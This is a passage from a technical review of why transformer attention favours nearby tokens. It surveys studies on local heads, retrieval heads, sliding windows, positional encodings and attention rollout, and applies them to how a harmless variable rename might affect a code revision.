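However, the local group includes token $i$ itself. That token supplies the query, so changing it can alter all the attention weights. Some of the "local" influence may therefore come from the token's effect on its own vector, and we can't tell how much comes from its neighbours.

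Pande and colleagues also scored each head by dividing its average attention weight on the local tokens by its average weight on all tokens, so a head with no preference scores 1. In a 30-token sentence, a score of 3 means the five local tokens receive half the weight. More than a quarter of the heads scored above 3 in four of the six tasks tested, which included two translation tasks. Far fewer heads had an equally strong preference for distant tokens with a grammatical link.

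They then trained models in which no encoder head could read a token more than two positions away:

| Task | Measure | Full attention | Local heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian translation | BLEU | 29.09 | 28.95 |
| English–German translation | BLEU | 30.01 | 30.12 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | Accuracy | 90.9% | 90.05% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | Accuracy | 91.8% | 89.75% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | Accuracy | 83.7% | 80.6% |
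| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | Accuracy | 90.8% | 88.3% |

The translation models lost almost nothing in BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human one. BERT lost between one and three percentage points. Pande and colleagues conclude that attention can be local "without affecting performance", which slightly understates BERT's losses.

These models could also use information from beyond the two-token limit. Each layer can pass information two positions further along, so the six layers of the translation encoder reach 12 tokens in each direction and BERT's twelve layers reach 24. That covers much of a typical sentence. The translation decoder also kept its unrestricted attention to the encoder's output. The researchers applied the softmax to all tokens before deleting the distant weights, so distant tokens could still affect the weights of local ones. The experiment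 shows that local heads are often enough for sentence-length tasks, but it is weak evidence about whole functions or files.

### How fast does the weight fall with distance?

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured the decline over 5 to 100 tokens in small decoder models. They used Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens, with 30 randomly chosen attending positions in each. For each distance $d$, they averaged the weight on the token exactly $d$ positions back over all layers and heads, and compared this average $A(d)$ with its value at five tokens:

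$$\text{decline}(d) = 1 - \frac{A(d)}{A(5)}$$

| Distance | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens (mean weight) | 0.0184 | 0.0110 | 0.0113 |
| 10 tokens | 52% lower | 45% lower | 38% lower |
| 20 tokens | 76% lower | 67% lower | 58% lower |
| 50 tokens | 90% lower | 85% lower | 79% lower |
| 80 tokens | 92% lower | 90% lower | 82% lower |
| 95 tokens | 91% lower | 87% lower | 81% lower |

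The mean attention weight falls steeply with distance at first, then levels off at around 50 tokens. At exactly 100 tokens, it jumps to 3.7 times its five-token value in LLaMA and 2.6 times in OPT, while in GPT-2 it rises to only 15% below that model's five-token value. Dangal and Shakya attribute the jump to the attention sink, because their sampling sometimes made the token 100 positions back the first token of the text. They left this distance out of their main analysis.

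They also caution that part of the decline occurs because each position has a fixed total weight to distribute. But a fixed total cannot by itself produce a preference for nearby tokens, since evenly distributed weights also add up to one and give every distance the same weight from any given position.

If we interpolate between the published distances and add up the weights, tokens 5 to 95 positions back receive about 29% of all attention in GPT-2, 21% in LLaMA and 30% in OPT. The other 70% to 80% goes to the nearest few tokens, to more distant text or to the first token, but we can't tell from these averages how it is divided. Because the experiment's measurements start at a distance of five tokens, we also can't calculate the total share that is local.

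Entropy also varies widely between layers, which the average hides. In OPT it falls from 3.91 in the first layer to 0.79 in the 23rd, equivalent to going from about 50 evenly weighted tokens to about two. LLaMA's attention is narrow in layer 3 (0.91), broader in layer 8 (2.25) and narrow again in layer 14 (1.02). Narrow attention may be on a neighbouring token, a relevant word far away or the sink.

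A few very large weights can dominate an average, so Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, ranked the weights from each position before averaging them. In GPT-2 models that they trained on neuroscience papers, both the nearest and the most distant tokens ranked highly. They found similar preferences in the existing models GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 on general text. Only the first token can be at the greatest possible distance, so the attention sink probably accounts for at least part of the preference for distant tokens.

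### Heads that fetch distant text

Some heads give a large weight to one relevant token hundreds of positions back. These weights barely show up when attention is averaged by distance, because the distance to the relevant token varies.

Researchers usually find these retrieval heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test, which *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes. They insert a short answer, the needle, at a random place among irrelevant passages and ask the model a question about it. If the model copies the answer correctly, they score each head by how often it attends to the needle token that the model is copying. Heads that score above a chosen threshold count as retrieval heads.

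By this kind of test, fewer than 5% of heads are retrieval heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which masking these heads sharply reduced factual accuracy on long texts, while masking other heads did not. Most heads are streaming heads, which attend to nearby tokens.

Other methods give much higher numbers. *PRISM* (2026) reports that DuoAttention classifies about 25% of heads as retrieval heads in models with ordinary attention and about 50% in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values. DuoAttention learns which heads need the full context, a broader criterion than copying a needle word for word.

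The simpler rule in *PRISM* counts a head as a retrieval head if more than about 10% of its attention weight falls outside a local window. The head in the worked example has 63% of its weight outside a ten-token window, so it would easily qualify. But nearly all of that weight is on the first token, and without it the figure is 7.5%. Applying the rule therefore requires accounting for this attention sink first.

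The percentage of heads that are retrieval heads also depends on how many heads the model has. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models of the same size with different numbers of heads, and found that those with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of their total.

Mean distance can also help identify heads that matter for distant content. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to language models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Removing the quarter of heads with the longest mean distance in each block lowered accuracy much more than removing the quarter with the shortest. The difference was larger when the relevant evidence was further from the masked token.

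Retrieval heads, which copy text from the context into the output, are a problem for the simple account of the proximity effect. A model revising a line of code has to copy most of that line into its answer. A few retrieval heads could carry much of the information from the referenced region to the output, even if the other 95% of heads were strictly local.

### Which heads can do without distant text?

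A head that gives high weight to nearby tokens may still get important information from distant ones. Cutting off the distant tokens tests whether the model can work without them. In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. They restricted some of the heads to a sliding window of 1,024 tokens, without retraining, and searched for the set of heads whose restriction did the least damage.

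A model can have over a thousand heads, far too many to try every combination, so BOSCH works in stages. It first goes through the layers from top to bottom, searching each one for the heads that are safest to restrict and recording how much accuracy falls. It then gives a higher quota of local heads to layers where accuracy falls less. Finally, it searches again within groups of layers with similar quotas to account for how their heads work together.

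The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. LongBench is a set of question-answering tasks on long texts. The last column shows the results when whole layers spaced through the network, rather than selected heads, become local.

| Share made local | Needle test, selected heads | LongBench, selected heads | Needle test, whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 57.1 | 99.1 |
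| 25% | 98.9 | 52.2 | 72.9 |
| 50% | 90.3 | 41.8 | 19.0 |
| 75% | 72.7 | 31.6 | 12.7 |
| 87.5% | 42.5 | 28.6 | 12.6 |

With a quarter of the heads made local, the four models lost at most two points on the needle test. BOSCH also used needle tests to choose the heads, so LongBench is the fairer measure, and the losses there were between 2 and 9 points. Even the heads that seem safest to restrict apparently attend to some useful distant text. Restricting whole layers is a much worse choice because a single layer often contains both local heads and heads that attend to distant text.

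Ghaddar and colleagues also tried ranking the heads once, from most local to most global, and restricting the most local ones to nearby tokens. One such ranking, DCAM, adapts a measure of attention within a window from Clark's study of BERT. With half of its heads made local using DCAM, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.4 on the needle test, close to the 90.3 it scored with BOSCH. With three quarters made local using DCAM, it scored only 22.6.

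They blame "entanglement", meaning that restricting some heads changes what the others do. BOSCH made some heads local at the 50% level that it did not select at higher levels. So a head's attention weights in the intact model are only a rough guide to whether it needs distant text.

### Models with built-in windows

Many recent open models have some layers that are local by design. In these sliding-window layers, the mask hides everything except the last $W$ tokens. This mainly saves memory, because a decoder stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and a local layer has to keep only the last $W$. The other layers are global and can attend to the whole text.

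Google's *Gemma explained* describes this design in Gemma 3, and Gemma 4 keeps nearly the same ratio of local to global layers, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Gemma 4's window sizes come from its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. *ZGCM-1* (2026), *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the first open model from the company Reflection, describe similar designs in three newer models.

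| Model | Local layers per global layer | Window, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 1,024 |
| Gemma 4, two smallest models | 4 or 5 | 512 |
| Gemma 4, three larger models | 5 | 1,024 |
| ZGCM-1 | 5 (27 local and 5 global in all) | 128 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3 | 2,048 |
| Beam | 5 | 512 |

Beam can take in a million tokens, but its local layers attend to only 512 at a time. Information can still travel further by passing through several layers. In ZGCM-1, five consecutive local layers can carry information from up to 635 tokens back, and the next global layer can attend to tokens at any distance.

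In practice, local layers relay information poorly over long distances. *INTRA* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a 4,096-token window in all 32 layers, which together could in principle carry information across about 131,000 tokens. The model scored 1.000 on a needle test with 4,000 tokens of text, but 0.111 with 32,000. The best alternative that kept some sparse global attention concentrated it in four layers and scored 0.923 on retrieval, compared with 0.130 when it was spread over 16.

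However, models with the same proportion of local layers can differ widely in how well they use distant text. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B have the same ratio of local to global layers and the same window size, but they score 13.5% and 66.4% on a retrieval test with 128,000-token inputs. Google changed many other things between the two versions, including the training and how the global layers handle position.

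Beam and Muse Glimmer apply RoPE only in their local layers, so the attention scores in their global layers do not depend explicitly on how far apart two tokens are. The global layers can still use positional information that the local layers have added to the residual stream.

Sliding windows can't explain a proximity effect like the one in the code-revision study. The methods there were short. A 512-token window covers even the greatest distance between a rewrite and the reviewed code, and ZGCM-1's 128-token window is almost three times as long as the median method. Within the window, the mask is the same for a token on the next line and one ten lines away, so any difference in how much attention they receive has to come from the attention scores.

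## Why do transformers favour nearby tokens?

Nearby text helps most in predicting the next token, so training rewards attention heads that attend to it. This is probably the main reason transformers favour nearby tokens, although some models also have a built-in penalty on attention to distant tokens. The rest of the architecture contributes less, because the causal mask pushes influence towards the start of the text, and the residual stream preserves the influence of the last token but not that of its neighbours.

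### Nearby text carries more information

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, measured how much the last few tokens reveal about the next one. Their measure, $m$-local entropy, is the average uncertainty about the next token when only the $m-1$ tokens before it are known:

$$H_m = -\sum_{c} p(c) \sum_{y} p(y \mid c)\,\log p(y \mid c)$$

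Here $c$ is a sequence of $m-1$ tokens and $y$ is a possible next token. They estimated this for about 200,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal, and for the same sentences with the tokens reordered.

| Text | 1 token known | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.67 | 4.27 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Reversed | 6.98 | 4.39 | 2.98 | 2.51 |
| Shuffled in groups of three | 8.12 | 5.05 | 3.68 | 3.39 |
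| Shuffled across the sentence | 8.77 | 5.73 | 4.60 | 4.41 |

For the last row, the researchers drew one random reordering for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length. Anyone who knew the reorderings could undo them, so the shuffled text is no less predictable overall. But the preceding token now comes from an arbitrary place in the original sentence, and knowing it leaves an uncertainty of 8.77 about the next token, compared with 6.67 when the words are in their original order.

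Small transformers also learned the shuffled texts less well. Across 124 versions of the corpus, the 4-local entropy accounted for 91.5% of the variance in the transformers' final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It accounted for 92.2% in LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. The LSTMs had no attention, so attention can't be the only cause of the difficulty.

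Natural text is a poor test of whether distance itself makes learning harder. Most of its dependencies are short, so a model gets more practice with those. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, therefore built artificial languages in which every dependency has the same length. They call a language $k$-antilocal if the last $k$ tokens, taken on their own, reveal nothing about the next one:

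$$I(W; C_n) = 0 \quad \text{for all } n \le k$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the next token $W$ and the $n$ tokens before it, $C_n$.

A small example shows how such a language works. Take two sets of three-letter words over the alphabet a, b, c:

- `aab`, `bbc` and `cca`, which repeat a letter and then move one letter on
- `abc`, `bca` and `cab`, which move one letter on at every step

The first letter of each word is random and determines the other two. Joining `aab cca` from one set and `bca abc` from the other gives `aabccabcaabc`, where neighbouring letters predict each other. Alternating letters from the two sequences instead gives `abacbacacbac`, where each predictable letter depends on the one two places back and its immediate neighbour doesn't help predict it.

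McInnerney and colleagues used six letters and interleaved between two and nine sequences, so the dependencies were two to nine tokens long. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch on each interleaved language and on its joined-up counterpart, using 80,000 sentences of about 1,000 tokens each. Every model came within 1% of the lowest possible loss, but the interleaved languages took longer to learn, and the delay generally grew with the length of the dependencies. Unlike models trained on the joined-up versions, models trained on the interleaved languages did no better than random guessing for long stretches of training.

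DeBERTa-v3, a masked model that fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, learned both kinds of language about equally fast. The delay may therefore come from predicting text from left to right. But unlike GPT-2, DeBERTa-v3 also keeps position and content separate throughout its layers, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

The two studies disagree on whether a lack of local information makes the final result worse or only slows learning. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the mix of short and long dependencies in earlier training texts could explain the difference. The amount of data may also matter. Someya and colleagues had about 5 million tokens of English, compared with roughly 80 million for each artificial language, so their models may not have had enough text to overcome a slow start.

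Neither group measured attention weights, so the claim that local information produces local heads is an inference. It is plausible because a head that attends to the last few tokens can lower the loss early in training. The GPT-2 results also show that a model can learn to use more distant tokens when the text requires it, at least over nine tokens.

### A penalty on distance

ALiBi makes attention favour nearby tokens by subtracting $md$ from the score of a token $d$ places back, where $m$ is the head's slope. The softmax turns this penalty into a factor of $e^{-md}$. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the resulting attention weight stays within constant multiples of $e^{-md}$ if the network's matrices and vectors stay bounded.

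For a token ten places back, the factor is 0.007 at a slope of 1/2 and 0.96 at a slope of 1/256. Even at the steeper slope, a good match in content can compensate for distance, because the token needs a score only 5 points higher than the attending token's own to receive the same weight.

RoPE gives no such guarantee. Each pair of entries that it rotates in the query and key contributes

$$r\cos(\varphi - d\theta)$$

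to the score, before the usual scaling. Here $r$ is the product of the two lengths, $\varphi$ is the angle between query and key before the rotation, and $\theta$ is the rotation per token. Suppose that a pair turns by one radian per token and that $\varphi = 0$. The cosine is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and −0.99 at distance 3, but it is back up to 0.96 at distance 6. If training changes $\varphi$ to 1, the peak moves to distance 1, and this pair favours the previous token.

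Wu and colleagues prove that RoPE makes attention decay with distance, but only if the head uses just the slowest-turning pair, the query and key point in nearly the same direction before the rotation, and the rotation over the whole text is at most about half a turn. Even then, the decay is tiny over short distances. At their typical figure of 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the cosine falls by only 0.005% over 100 tokens. This is far too little to explain the steep decline that Dangal and Shakya measured in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which uses RoPE, so the locality there must come from faster pairs or from the queries and keys the model has learned to produce.

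Chowdhury shows that RoPE has no effect of its own before training. An untrained model's queries and keys point in random directions, and rotating a random direction gives another random direction. In an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, the influence profiles with and without RoPE had a rank correlation of 0.99.

### Smooth positional vectors

Training can also create locality through the residual stream. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged the residual stream at each position over thousands of texts and subtracted the overall mean. This leaves a positional vector, the part that depends on a token's position, not on the text. In GPT-2, the positional vectors trace a smooth curve, so neighbouring positions have very similar vectors.

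They derive local attention from this. One part of the attention score between two tokens comes from comparing their positional vectors, and it varies smoothly because the vectors do. This part is often the largest. So if a token's score peaks at its own position, its neighbours must also score highly. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part peaked at the token's own position for over 80% of positions.

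The argument explains why a preference for a token's own position spreads to its neighbours, but it assumes that preference. The argument also seems to matter less in newer designs. The size of the positional vectors, relative to the residual stream after subtracting its mean, was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, about 0.3 in BLOOM and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. BLOOM and Llama 2 apply position inside attention, so the residual stream doesn't have to carry as much positional information.

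The smoothness of positional vectors depends on the training data. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on addition problems and found abrupt jumps between the vectors of neighbouring positions. Slowly varying patterns accounted for about 50% of the structure they measured in these vectors, compared with 99% in GPT-2. The small transformer still scored above 99% on problems like those in its training data, so a transformer doesn't need smooth positional vectors to do its task.

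### Following influence through the layers

Attention weights in one layer do not show how much each input token affects the result, because information passes through many layers. Attention rollout estimates this by multiplying the attention matrices together. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, write it as

$$P = R^{(T)} R^{(T-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}, \qquad R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

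The matrix $A^{(t)}$ contains the attention weights of layer $t$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves each position unchanged. $\lambda_t$ is the share of the layer's result that comes from attention, and the rest comes from the residual stream. Each row of $P$ sums to one, and the last row gives each input token's share of the influence on the final position.

Take three tokens and two layers, with each position attending equally to itself and everything before it:

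$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without a residual stream, $\lambda = 1$. After one layer, the first position contains only token 1, the second is half token 1, and the third is one third token 1. The last position then averages the three, so token 1 gets a weight of $(1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3$, or 0.611. Tokens 2 and 3 get 0.278 and 0.111. Token 1 gains influence because every later position already contains some of it, not because any head gives it extra weight.

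If attention and the residual stream contribute equally, $\lambda = 1/2$. The last position now keeps two thirds of its own content in each layer, half through the residual stream and one sixth by attending to itself. After two layers, token 3 therefore has an influence of $2/3 \times 2/3$, or 0.444. Token 1 has 0.319 and token 2 has 0.236, so the middle token has the least influence.

The same calculation with ten layers shows how much depends on $\lambda$:

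| Layers | Attention's share ($\lambda$) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 0.905 | 0.078 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.304 | 0.194 | 0.502 |

Wu and colleagues prove the general result for networks without a residual stream. With more layers, all the influence moves to the first token, and every other token's share shrinks exponentially. A sliding window slows this but does not prevent it.

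A penalty on distance works in the opposite direction. With ALiBi, they calculate that the most influential token after $t$ layers is about $t/(e^m - 1)$ places back. At a slope $m$ of 1/2, this is about 18 tokens after 12 layers and 55 after 36. So the network as a whole may favour tokens further back even when every layer favours the nearest ones.

They also trained small attention-only networks to find the right label among eight labelled items. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favoured earlier items more strongly. ALiBi and RoPE shifted the preference towards recent items, and ALiBi shifted it much more. When the right item was always first or last in training, two-layer networks with RoPE did worse in the middle than at either end. A dip in the middle can therefore come from the training data as well as from the architecture.

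### How much does attention contribute in each layer?

Real models don't give all their influence to the first token. Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that this is because attention's share is often small and varies between layers. They estimate it from the sizes of the vectors in a normal run of the model:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X_t \rVert + \lVert U_t \rVert - \lVert X_{t-1} \rVert}{2\,\lVert X_t \rVert}$$

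$X_{t-1}$ is the residual stream before the attention part of layer $t$, $U_t$ is what attention adds, and $X_t$ is their sum. If $X_{t-1}$ has length 9 and attention adds a vector of length 1 in the same direction, $\lambda_t$ is 0.1.

The study compared three mixing rules in 30 settings, pairing each of ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters with each of three collections of text. In each setting, it measured the gradient influence of tokens on the predicted next token, averaged over many 256-token texts. A rule's score is the average distance its predicted influence would have to move to match this measured profile. A score of 1 would mean moving all of it from one end of the text to the other.

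| Mixing rule | Attention's share | Mean distance to measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only, as in Wu and colleagues | 1 | 0.62 |
| Fixed, from an earlier rollout method by Abnar and Zuidema | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| Measured | Varies by layer | 0.09 |

The measured shares gave the best match in all 30 settings. They also matched best when the researchers set one token's embedding to zero at a time instead of using gradients. In that test, their mean distance was 0.10, compared with 0.64 and 0.63 for the alternatives.

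However, the two other rules are easy to beat here because the models have 28 to 80 layers, and at that depth both rules put nearly all the influence on the first token. A flat profile, which gives every token the same influence, would be harder to beat. The advantage also shrinks for some models on longer texts. At 2,048 tokens, on the three ALiBi models with about 7 billion parameters, the fixed rule scored 0.15 to 0.20 and the measured shares scored 0.14 to 0.16.

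The formula for attention's share matters too. A simpler formula, which divides the length of the attention update by the sum of the two lengths, gave a mean distance of 0.24 on one of the text collections, compared with 0.10 for the formula above. The simpler formula did better on three of the five ALiBi models but much worse on every RoPE model.

The best evidence that the balance between attention and the residual stream matters comes from changing it. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of attention by 0.8 or 1.2 in every layer of six models. Weaker attention should increase the influence of the last tokens and reduce that of the first, and stronger attention should do the reverse. All 24 changes were in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. Most were smaller than predicted. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, weakening attention raised the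 last 26 tokens' share of influence by 2.2 percentage points, compared with a predicted 5.3.

These results isolate the effect of the architecture better for some models than for others. For the ALiBi models, the researchers removed all content from the attention scores and kept only the mask and the slopes, yet the prediction for Falcon-7B differed from the measured profile by only 0.03 on one text collection. They couldn't do this for RoPE, which has no effect without queries and keys to rotate, so those predictions use averages of what trained heads pass on. Chowdhury objects that attention's share also comes from trained models, which makes it hard to separate the architecture from what the models have learned.

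### What an untrained network favours

Chowdhury avoids this problem by starting with random weights. Queries and keys then have almost nothing in common, so each position attends about equally to itself and all earlier positions, as in the three-token example. For $H$ layers without a residual stream, the influence of a token at relative position $x$ in a long text is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

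where $x$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With two layers, the influence is 2.30 one tenth of the way through the text, 0.69 in the middle and 0.11 at nine tenths, compared with 1 for a flat profile. A residual stream adds a spike at the last token. This theory matched the measured profile of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with a rank correlation of 0.99.

Chowdhury describes the result as a U-shape that exists "before any training", but its right-hand side is only one token wide. The influence given by the formula falls all the way to the end of the text, and the residual stream raises it only for the last token. The tokens just before that one have the least influence. An untrained transformer of this kind therefore favours only the token at the current position, not nearby tokens in general.

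Training widens the spike in influence near the end of the text. In the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, Chowdhury found that high influence extended over the last 10% to 15% of the text, or roughly 200 to 300 tokens. Influence in the middle stayed comparatively low, and the ratio of the highest influence to the lowest rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 afterwards. Chowdhury attributes this larger gap to the architecture, arguing that positions with little influence also receive little of the training signal. But a model that has learned to favour informative nearby text would also show a larger gap, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

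### What about a region in the middle?

These theories describe how earlier text influences the position where the model generates its next token. They can explain why text near the end of the context matters more, and often why text at the start does too, but not why changes around a referenced region in the middle should matter more than changes elsewhere.

Suppose a prompt contains a 100-line file followed by a request to correct line 50. The predicted profile is low around line 50 and higher towards both ends. It would be the same for a request about line 20, because the theories average over many texts and don't account for the request in any of them. They therefore give no reason to expect line 49 to matter more than line 30.

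The predictions are also too coarse for the distances in the code-revision study. A mean distance of 0.09 on a 256-token text means the predicted influence is off by about 23 tokens on average, whereas the median distance between a rewrite and the reviewed code was 8.5 tokens.

Rollout can still describe the first part of an indirect route to the output, through the vectors at line 50. The row of $P$ for a token there shows how much each earlier token contributes to its vector. For the second part, the final position has to read from line 50 in particular. That depends on matching the request to the code, and the averages remove that kind of content.

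One of Chowdhury's experiments suggests that influence can follow a pattern of its own within the middle of a text. The experiment used 200 sequences, each made of 300-token excerpts from different documents with no markers between them. In the pretrained model, influence on the final position spiked sharply at the boundaries between excerpts. Chowdhury reports a smaller U-shape between each boundary and the next, and attributes it to the same causal mask effect that produces the U-shape across the whole text.

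The evidence for this is weak. Chowdhury plots the smaller U-shapes but doesn't measure them. The untrained network had the same causal mask but no spikes at the boundaries, so the mask alone can't produce them. The model has probably learned to detect where the subject changes. It might treat the tags around a piece of reviewed code in a similar way, which would give text near the tags extra influence wherever the tags appear. The experiment didn't include any such markers.

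## How can a small change near the referenced region alter the output?

A change near the referenced region can alter the model's vectors for that region, change what the model copies into its answer, or draw attention away from other tokens. Experiments have shown each effect separately, mostly on tasks other than code revision. The claim that a harmless rewrite can make a code revision fail through these effects is still an inference.

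Suppose a decoder model receives this Java method and review comment, and has to write out the corrected method:

```
1  boolean update(Profile profile) {
2      long start = clock.now();
3      repo.save(profile);
4      timer.record(clock.now() - start);
5      return true;
6  }
Comment on line 3: profile may be null, so check it before saving.
```

The correct answer adds `if (profile == null) return false;` before line 3 and copies everything else. Renaming `start` to `qwert` in lines 2 and 4 changes neither line 3 nor the fix, so the new correct answer only replaces `start` with `qwert`.

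### Mixing in the early layers

The name `start` is probably a single token, while `qwert` probably splits into two or three. The vectors at those positions change immediately, but information about the new name can reach other positions only through attention. In the first few layers, attention draws much of its information from nearby tokens.

Interpretability researchers cut long prompts down to the last few tokens before a chosen token, then compared that token's residual stream with the one from the full prompt. With five tokens left, the two vectors were much more alike in the early layers than later on, with the similarity falling gradually until about layer 10 and then levelling off. Even after the first layer, keeping five tokens preserved the vector much better than keeping only the token itself, so the neighbours were already contributing. But the match was rarely close to perfect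 even with ten tokens, which means that early layers also bring in some information from further away. Punctuation, which is common in code, depended on distant text more than word fragments did.

GPT-2's weights suggest the same preference. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds that the model's first attention layer attends more to related tokens and to close ones.

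In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) measured how Llama-2-7B combines information from adjacent tokens in its early layers. They split words that the model normally receives whole, such as "poor" into `po` and `or`. They then paired words that share their second piece, one that the model had successfully put back together and one that it had not. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (counting from zero) from the successful word into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between them. This evidence doesn't show how much renaming a variable changes the line below it.

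On a measure that suits both cases, the same swap closed 51% of the gap for split words and 6% for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". So early attention does a lot to join the pieces of `qwert`, but this gives little reason to expect a large change in `repo` on the next line, though later layers could still add to that change.

Renaming also leaves much of the model's information about a variable intact. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a variable's role, such as accumulating a total or stepping through a loop, from the residual streams of five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. After neutral renaming, a classifier ranked a variable with the role above one without it about 88% of the time, only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points less often than before. This doesn't prove that the models use the information.

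### Two pathways through an attention head

Chowdhury separates two ways in which a changed token can act through attention. If $\mathbf{h}_j$ is the vector that enters a layer at position $j$, and $\mathbf{h}'_i$ is the vector at position $i$ after a single attention head has added its result, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}'_i}{\partial \mathbf{h}_j} = \delta_{ij} I + \underbrace{a_{ij} W_V W_O}_{\text{value pathway}} + \underbrace{\Big(\sum_{k \le i} \frac{\partial a_{ik}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_j}\, v_k\Big) W_O}_{\text{score pathway}}$$

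The first term is the residual stream, which matters only when $i = j$. $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices. In the value pathway, the attention weights stay fixed, but the head reads different content from token $j$. In the score pathway, the change alters the attention weights, including those on unchanged tokens.

In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If these weights stay fixed, adding 1 to the first token's value moves the head's output by 0.665, and adding 1 to the third token's value moves it by 0.090. The first change has 7.4 times the effect because the two tokens' scores differ by 2 and $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

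For the score pathway, suppose the first token's value is 1 and the other two are 0, so the output is 0.665. Raising the second token's score from 1 to 2 changes the weights to 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the output drops to 0.468. The head now reads less from the first token even though that token, its score and its value have not changed. Renaming a variable on line 2 could likewise reduce what a head reads from line 3.

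For a very small change in one score $s_{im}$, the effect on the output works out as

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial s_{im}} = a_{im}\,(v_m - z_i)$$

So changing a token's score affects the output more if the token already has a high weight and if its value differs from the head's average. The effect through both pathways is proportional to the changed token's weight, but a token with little attention can still alter the output substantially if a change, such as a new name, makes its score jump. If the third token's score rises from 0 to 4, its weight rises from 0.090 to 0.844, and the first token's weight falls to 0.114.

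The balance between the two pathways in trained models is less clear. Chowdhury shows that the score pathway almost vanishes in a wide untrained network, where queries and keys are random. When Chowdhury trained a new Qwen2-0.5B for 100 steps, sharp spikes appeared in the gradient influence within about 50 steps. Chowdhury attributes the spikes to the score pathway, but this is an inference because the experiment measured only the total influence.

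Busigin and Pinter found that when a word is split into pieces, the first piece affects the second almost entirely through its value vectors. Swapping queries, keys or attention weights had almost no effect. This supports the idea that the value pathway joins word pieces in an early layer. Heads that attend to matching text later in the network may well behave differently.

### Do unfamiliar tokens draw attention?

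A name could trigger the score pathway simply by being unusual. In an early test, *Attention-likelihood relationship in transformers* (2023) replaced words with less likely ones and found that the unexpected tokens then contributed less to their own vectors, particularly in higher layers.

In a newer test, Wei, Gao and colleagues (*Word Form Matters*, 2025) found the opposite. They scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and gave the scrambled words to three Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The more they scrambled a word, the more its last piece attended to the word's own pieces, in every layer. Removing the surrounding text changed the pattern little.

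The two results may not conflict. Wei and colleagues used words that are a single token when spelled correctly and added up attention over all the pieces of the scrambled version, so part of the increase could come from having more pieces to attend to. A name like `qwert` also splits into pieces, so their setting is closer to the example. But both studies measured what the odd word attends to, whereas the score pathway in the example depends on how much other positions attend to the odd word.

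*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the attention given to messages inserted into a model's context and their effect on its behaviour. A scrambled message with the most unusual tokens got the most attention from the text the model wrote next, but it had no effect on the model's behaviour. So odd text can attract attention without meaningfully changing the output.

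### Following a small change through a code model

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, come closest to tracing such a change. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made two altered versions of each. One changed a cue in a name or comment, such as "even" to "odd", without changing what the program did. The other changed the code so that the cue was wrong. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to predict what the functions return.

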